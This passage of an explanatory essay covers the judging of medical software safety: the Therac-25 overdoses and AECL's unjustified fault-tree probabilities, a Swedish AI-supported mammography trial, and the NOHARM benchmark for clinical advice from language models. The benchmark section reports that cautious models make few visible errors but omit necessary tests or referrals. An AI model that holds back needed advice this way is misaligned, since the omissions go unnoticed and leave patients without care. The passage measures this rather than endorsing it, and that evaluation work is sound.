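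The classes can leave out probability because they determine only how much work the software needs. Whether the pump may go on sale is a separate yes-or-no decision, and ISO 14971 includes probability in that decision. The estimate covers the chances that the valve sticks, that the nurse notices and that the patient survives. The software's failure rate is often the only figure missing, so manufacturers tend to make the pump safe with parts whose failure rates they can measure.

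## Three medical systems judged both ways

The hospital's dose programs are imaginary, so their failure rates and costs could be chosen to suit the examples. Data on real systems are poorer, and the figures are sometimes invented. This section covers a radiation machine from the 1980s, AI support in breast-cancer screening, and language models that advise doctors. They differ in how much of the right behaviour anyone could have written down beforehand.

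### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Electron treatment used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, because the filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could reach the patient at a dangerous strength.

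An earlier model, the Therac-20, had *interlocks*, circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off in such a situation whatever the software did. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that three of them died from the effects.

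In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software needed about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets and checked for corrections only at the start of that time. The operator finished the correction within those 8 seconds, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Instead of 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), the patient received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The radiation overloaded the sensors, so the console showed too small a dose, and the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient died five months later. By then the same fault had killed a second patient at the hospital.

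The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While the machine was being set up, the software repeatedly added 1 to a variable, and it checked the turntable only when the variable was not zero. The variable could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient, who may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Nobody has established which faults caused the other three overdoses.

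The Therac-25's software was incorrect, but so was the Therac-20's, which also had the Tyler fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then not for months. The students were triggering the fault by making unusual corrections at the keyboard, and the interlocks were keeping the beam off. An FDA reviewer also complained of an apparent lack of written specifications for the Therac-25's software, which left little to judge its correctness against.

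A yes-or-no verdict on one property would have been far more useful. Jackson argues that a dependable radiotherapy system may become unavailable but must never overdose a patient. For the Therac machines, the property could be that the strong beam never comes on unless the X-ray equipment is in place. The Therac-20 had this property despite the Tyler fault, but the Therac-25 did not.

AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes and gives each one a probability. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It still gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, apparently counting only hardware faults in the computer. Leveson and Turner report that AECL justified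 neither number.

The accidents allow a rough check of AECL's figure. Hospitals installed eleven machines, and the one in Tyler treated more than 500 patients in its first two years. If all eleven treated 250 patients a year for four years, which is generous because some started later, they treated 11,000 patients. At 30 sessions each (the first Tyler victim's prescription works out at 33), that makes 330,000 treatments, so the six overdoses come to one in 55,000. The two in Tyler, which best fit "wrong mode", come to one in 165,000. If AECL's figure is a chance per treatment, it is one in 250 million, about 1,500 times too low. It would still be far too low if the estimate of treatments were wrong by a factor of ten. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, which roughly agrees with that estimate.

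The difference matters when someone has to decide whether an interlock is worth its price. This table values a death at $14.2 million, ignores injuries, and assumes that every "wrong mode" event would be fatal:

| | AECL's figure for "wrong mode" | Estimate from the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal overdose per treatment | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 110,000 |
| Expected cost per treatment | 6 cents | $129 |
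| Expected cost per machine per year | $426 | $968,000 |

An interlock costing $5,000 would take almost 12 years to pay for itself by AECL's figure, and about two days by the other.

The second estimate uses hindsight. Before the accidents, the best number AECL had was probably its testing record, which its quality assurance manager described as 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours were free of failures and typical of hospital work, the 3/n rule would support only an upper limit of one failure in 900 hours, which is too weak to justify removing an interlock. Leaving the box in the fault tree empty would have been better than entering 4 × 10⁻⁹, because engineers would have had to ask what happens if the software fails. Device rules now require manufacturers to ask this when they choose a safety class.

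Another invented number did harm after the accidents had begun. When a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the problem. It redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". That December a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn. The staff asked AECL, which replied that the machine could not have been responsible. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed in an overdose because of the claimed improvement, which the physicist converted to 10,000,000 per cent. Leveson guesses that AECL had multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of other interlocks, in which case the calculation would not have covered the software.

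Counting failures in use would not have been much better, because few people recognised them. At one clinic the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so operators learned to ignore its messages. American hospitals also did not have to report injuries to the manufacturer at the time. The operational profile was changing too, as the Tyler operator became quicker at the keyboard with practice, which made a correction within 8 seconds more likely even though nobody had changed the code. Entropic Thoughts stresses that the fault was consistently reproducible, and the hospital's physicist learned to trigger it at will by typing fast enough.

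After the second Yakima accident, an FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find all the ways the software might fail. The FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. A consultant hired by AECL to inspect the code found no way for the software controlling the beam's spread and energy to go wrong, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in that result. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. It was better to decide this way, by asking a yes-or-no question about the one property that mattered and treating "we can't tell" as a no.

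### AI support in breast-cancer screening

Nobody can write a similar rule for mammograms, because a woman with cancer and a woman without it can have images that look alike, and no program can then be right about both. Judged strictly, the software and every radiologist would be incorrect, so the useful comparison is between the two, as Meyer concedes for image analysis.

Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to one with AI support (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and, as Lund University explains, marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of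 an artificial intelligence model*). About 90 per cent of the AI-supported examinations needed only one reader.

The table combines the trial's results with the detection rates in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field:

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
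| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ASCO Post gives the sizes of the two groups as 53,043 and 52,872 women, so about 82 cancers appeared between screenings with AI and 93 without. That is 12 per cent fewer per woman, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI support was *non-inferior*, meaning that it did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent. The interval's upper limit of 18 per cent narrowly met that standard.

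The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread. Adding the first two rows gives about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without, although random assignment should have made the groups alike. AI support probably found some cancers that would otherwise have come to light after the trial, and perhaps some that would never have done any harm. Finding either kind raises the percentage without reducing the number of cancers that appear between screenings. Finding a dangerous tumour years early benefits the patient, but finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary treatment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* is about this third kind of harm, after missed cancers and false alarms. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive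 and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Longer follow-up would give stronger evidence.

Weighing the errors against each other requires putting a cost on each. A woman can die because her cancer was diagnosed late. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that a false alarm brings anxiety and sometimes an unnecessary invasive procedure. Suppose each cancer that appears between screenings costs $100,000 and each false alarm costs $1,000. (Some of these cancers grow so fast that no reader could have caught them, but that should affect both groups equally.) At those costs, AI support saves $21 per woman through fewer cancers between screenings. At the ends of the confidence interval, it saves $62 or loses $32.

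It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. If each reading costs $10, that saves another $9 per woman. The total then lies between a saving of about $70 and a loss of about $23, so AI support is probably cheaper.

The harm of a false alarm doesn't affect this comparison, because both methods produced about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women. It would matter if a hospital wanted to adjust the software. Suppose a more sensitive setting finds one more cancer for every 20 extra false alarms. The change is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Patients and health services may well disagree about how much worse a missed cancer is, and no trial can settle that.

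These figures are also for one version of the software, used with radiologists in one programme. The trial used version 1.7 and finished enrolling women in December 2022, more than three years before the results came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 per cent. The two versions were practically equal for cancers that appeared between screenings. A hospital that installs the newer version therefore assumes that the rest of the trial's results still apply.

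Yes-or-no verdicts still suit the ordinary software around the AI. A hospital could demand a proof that every examination with a score of 10 goes to two radiologists and that no score ends up in another woman's file. But the trial is a much better guide to whether to use AI support, because requiring correctness would have ruled out both methods.

### Language models that give clinical advice

When a doctor asks a language model about a patient, the worst mistake in its recommendations may be an omission. *First, do NOHARM* presents a benchmark designed to catch such omissions. It uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists at Stanford for advice, and 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. Physicians rated how harmful it would be to take each inappropriate action and to omit each appropriate one, and a model loses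 marks for both kinds of error.

In the first version, from December 2025, the best of 31 models made 12 severely harmful errors in the 100 cases and the worst made 40. About 77 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. A revision in 2026 added ten altered versions of each case and tested newer systems, including four built for clinical use. They risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, while doing nothing would have risked it in 37 per cent.

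Ranking models by harm gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Suppose one model makes two correct recommendations but omits an emergency department referral, which counts as severe harm. Another makes ten recommendations, including the referral and two unnecessary tests that each do mild harm. The first model's recommendations are 100 per cent correct and the second's are 80 per cent correct. But the benchmark gives mild harm a weight of 1 and severe harm a weight of 24, so the first model scores 24 points of harm and the second scores 2.

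The first version of the benchmark showed a similar pattern. OpenAI's o3 mini was best at avoiding recommendations of doubtful value, but it gave a complete set of the important ones in only 28 per cent of cases, the lowest share of any model. Safety scores had no significant correlation with results on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. Their correlation with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was 0.61, which leaves more than 60 per cent of the variation in safety unexplained. These models are now old, but the same mismatch can arise in newer ones, because a cautious model that says little makes few visible mistakes. In the hospital's example, refusing a prescription did little harm because a pharmacist took over, but nobody is alerted when a model leaves a necessary test off a list.

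Even measures of severe harm can rank the same options differently. In the first version, doing nothing caused 29 severe errors, fewer than the 40 of the worst models. But it affected more patients, with at least one severe error in about one case in 3.5, against one in 4.5 for the worst model, because the bad models made several errors in the same cases. An expected cost would add up all the errors, while a hospital that wants to know how many patients are at risk would count cases.

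Twenty-nine physicians, 23 of them specialists, set the severity grades. Three rated each action without seeing each other's ratings, and an error counted as severe only if all three called it severe. If one of them chose "moderate", the error was graded moderate, which keeps the count of severe errors low. The physicians considered only medical harm, not financial harm, and patients did not take part in the grading.

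Letting language models grade the harm would be cheaper, but they may not agree. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different models' scores had an agreement of 0.042, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The paper's own framework uses a panel of models instead of a single judge. In the revised *First, do NOHARM*, model judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their task was easier. They only had to decide whether an answer included an action that physicians had already graded.

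The benchmark's cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so they don't represent a hospital's whole range of patients. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a doctor would notice a bad recommendation before acting on it, so it leaves out Srivastava's second factor, the chance that a failure leads to harm.

Comparing models with doctors on the same cases avoids part of this problem. In the first version, a small sample of ten physicians handled 30 of the cases without AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The revision reports that AI help reduced harm in a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote 606 treatment plans, some with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Plans that combined all of the doctor's and the model's suggestions would have scored higher than the model alone, so the doctors still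 noticed things the model had missed.

Grading by harm is clearly a better way to choose between models than an exam score or a verdict of "incorrect", which applies to all of them. To decide whether doctors should use one, a hospital would need the same kind of comparison on its own patients. The hospital can still insist on yes-or-no guarantees for narrow dangers. For example, a small separate program could block any recommended drug that appears on the patient's allergy list, and somebody could prove that it always does. But omissions are the larger danger, and the program could not add a test or referral that the model left out.
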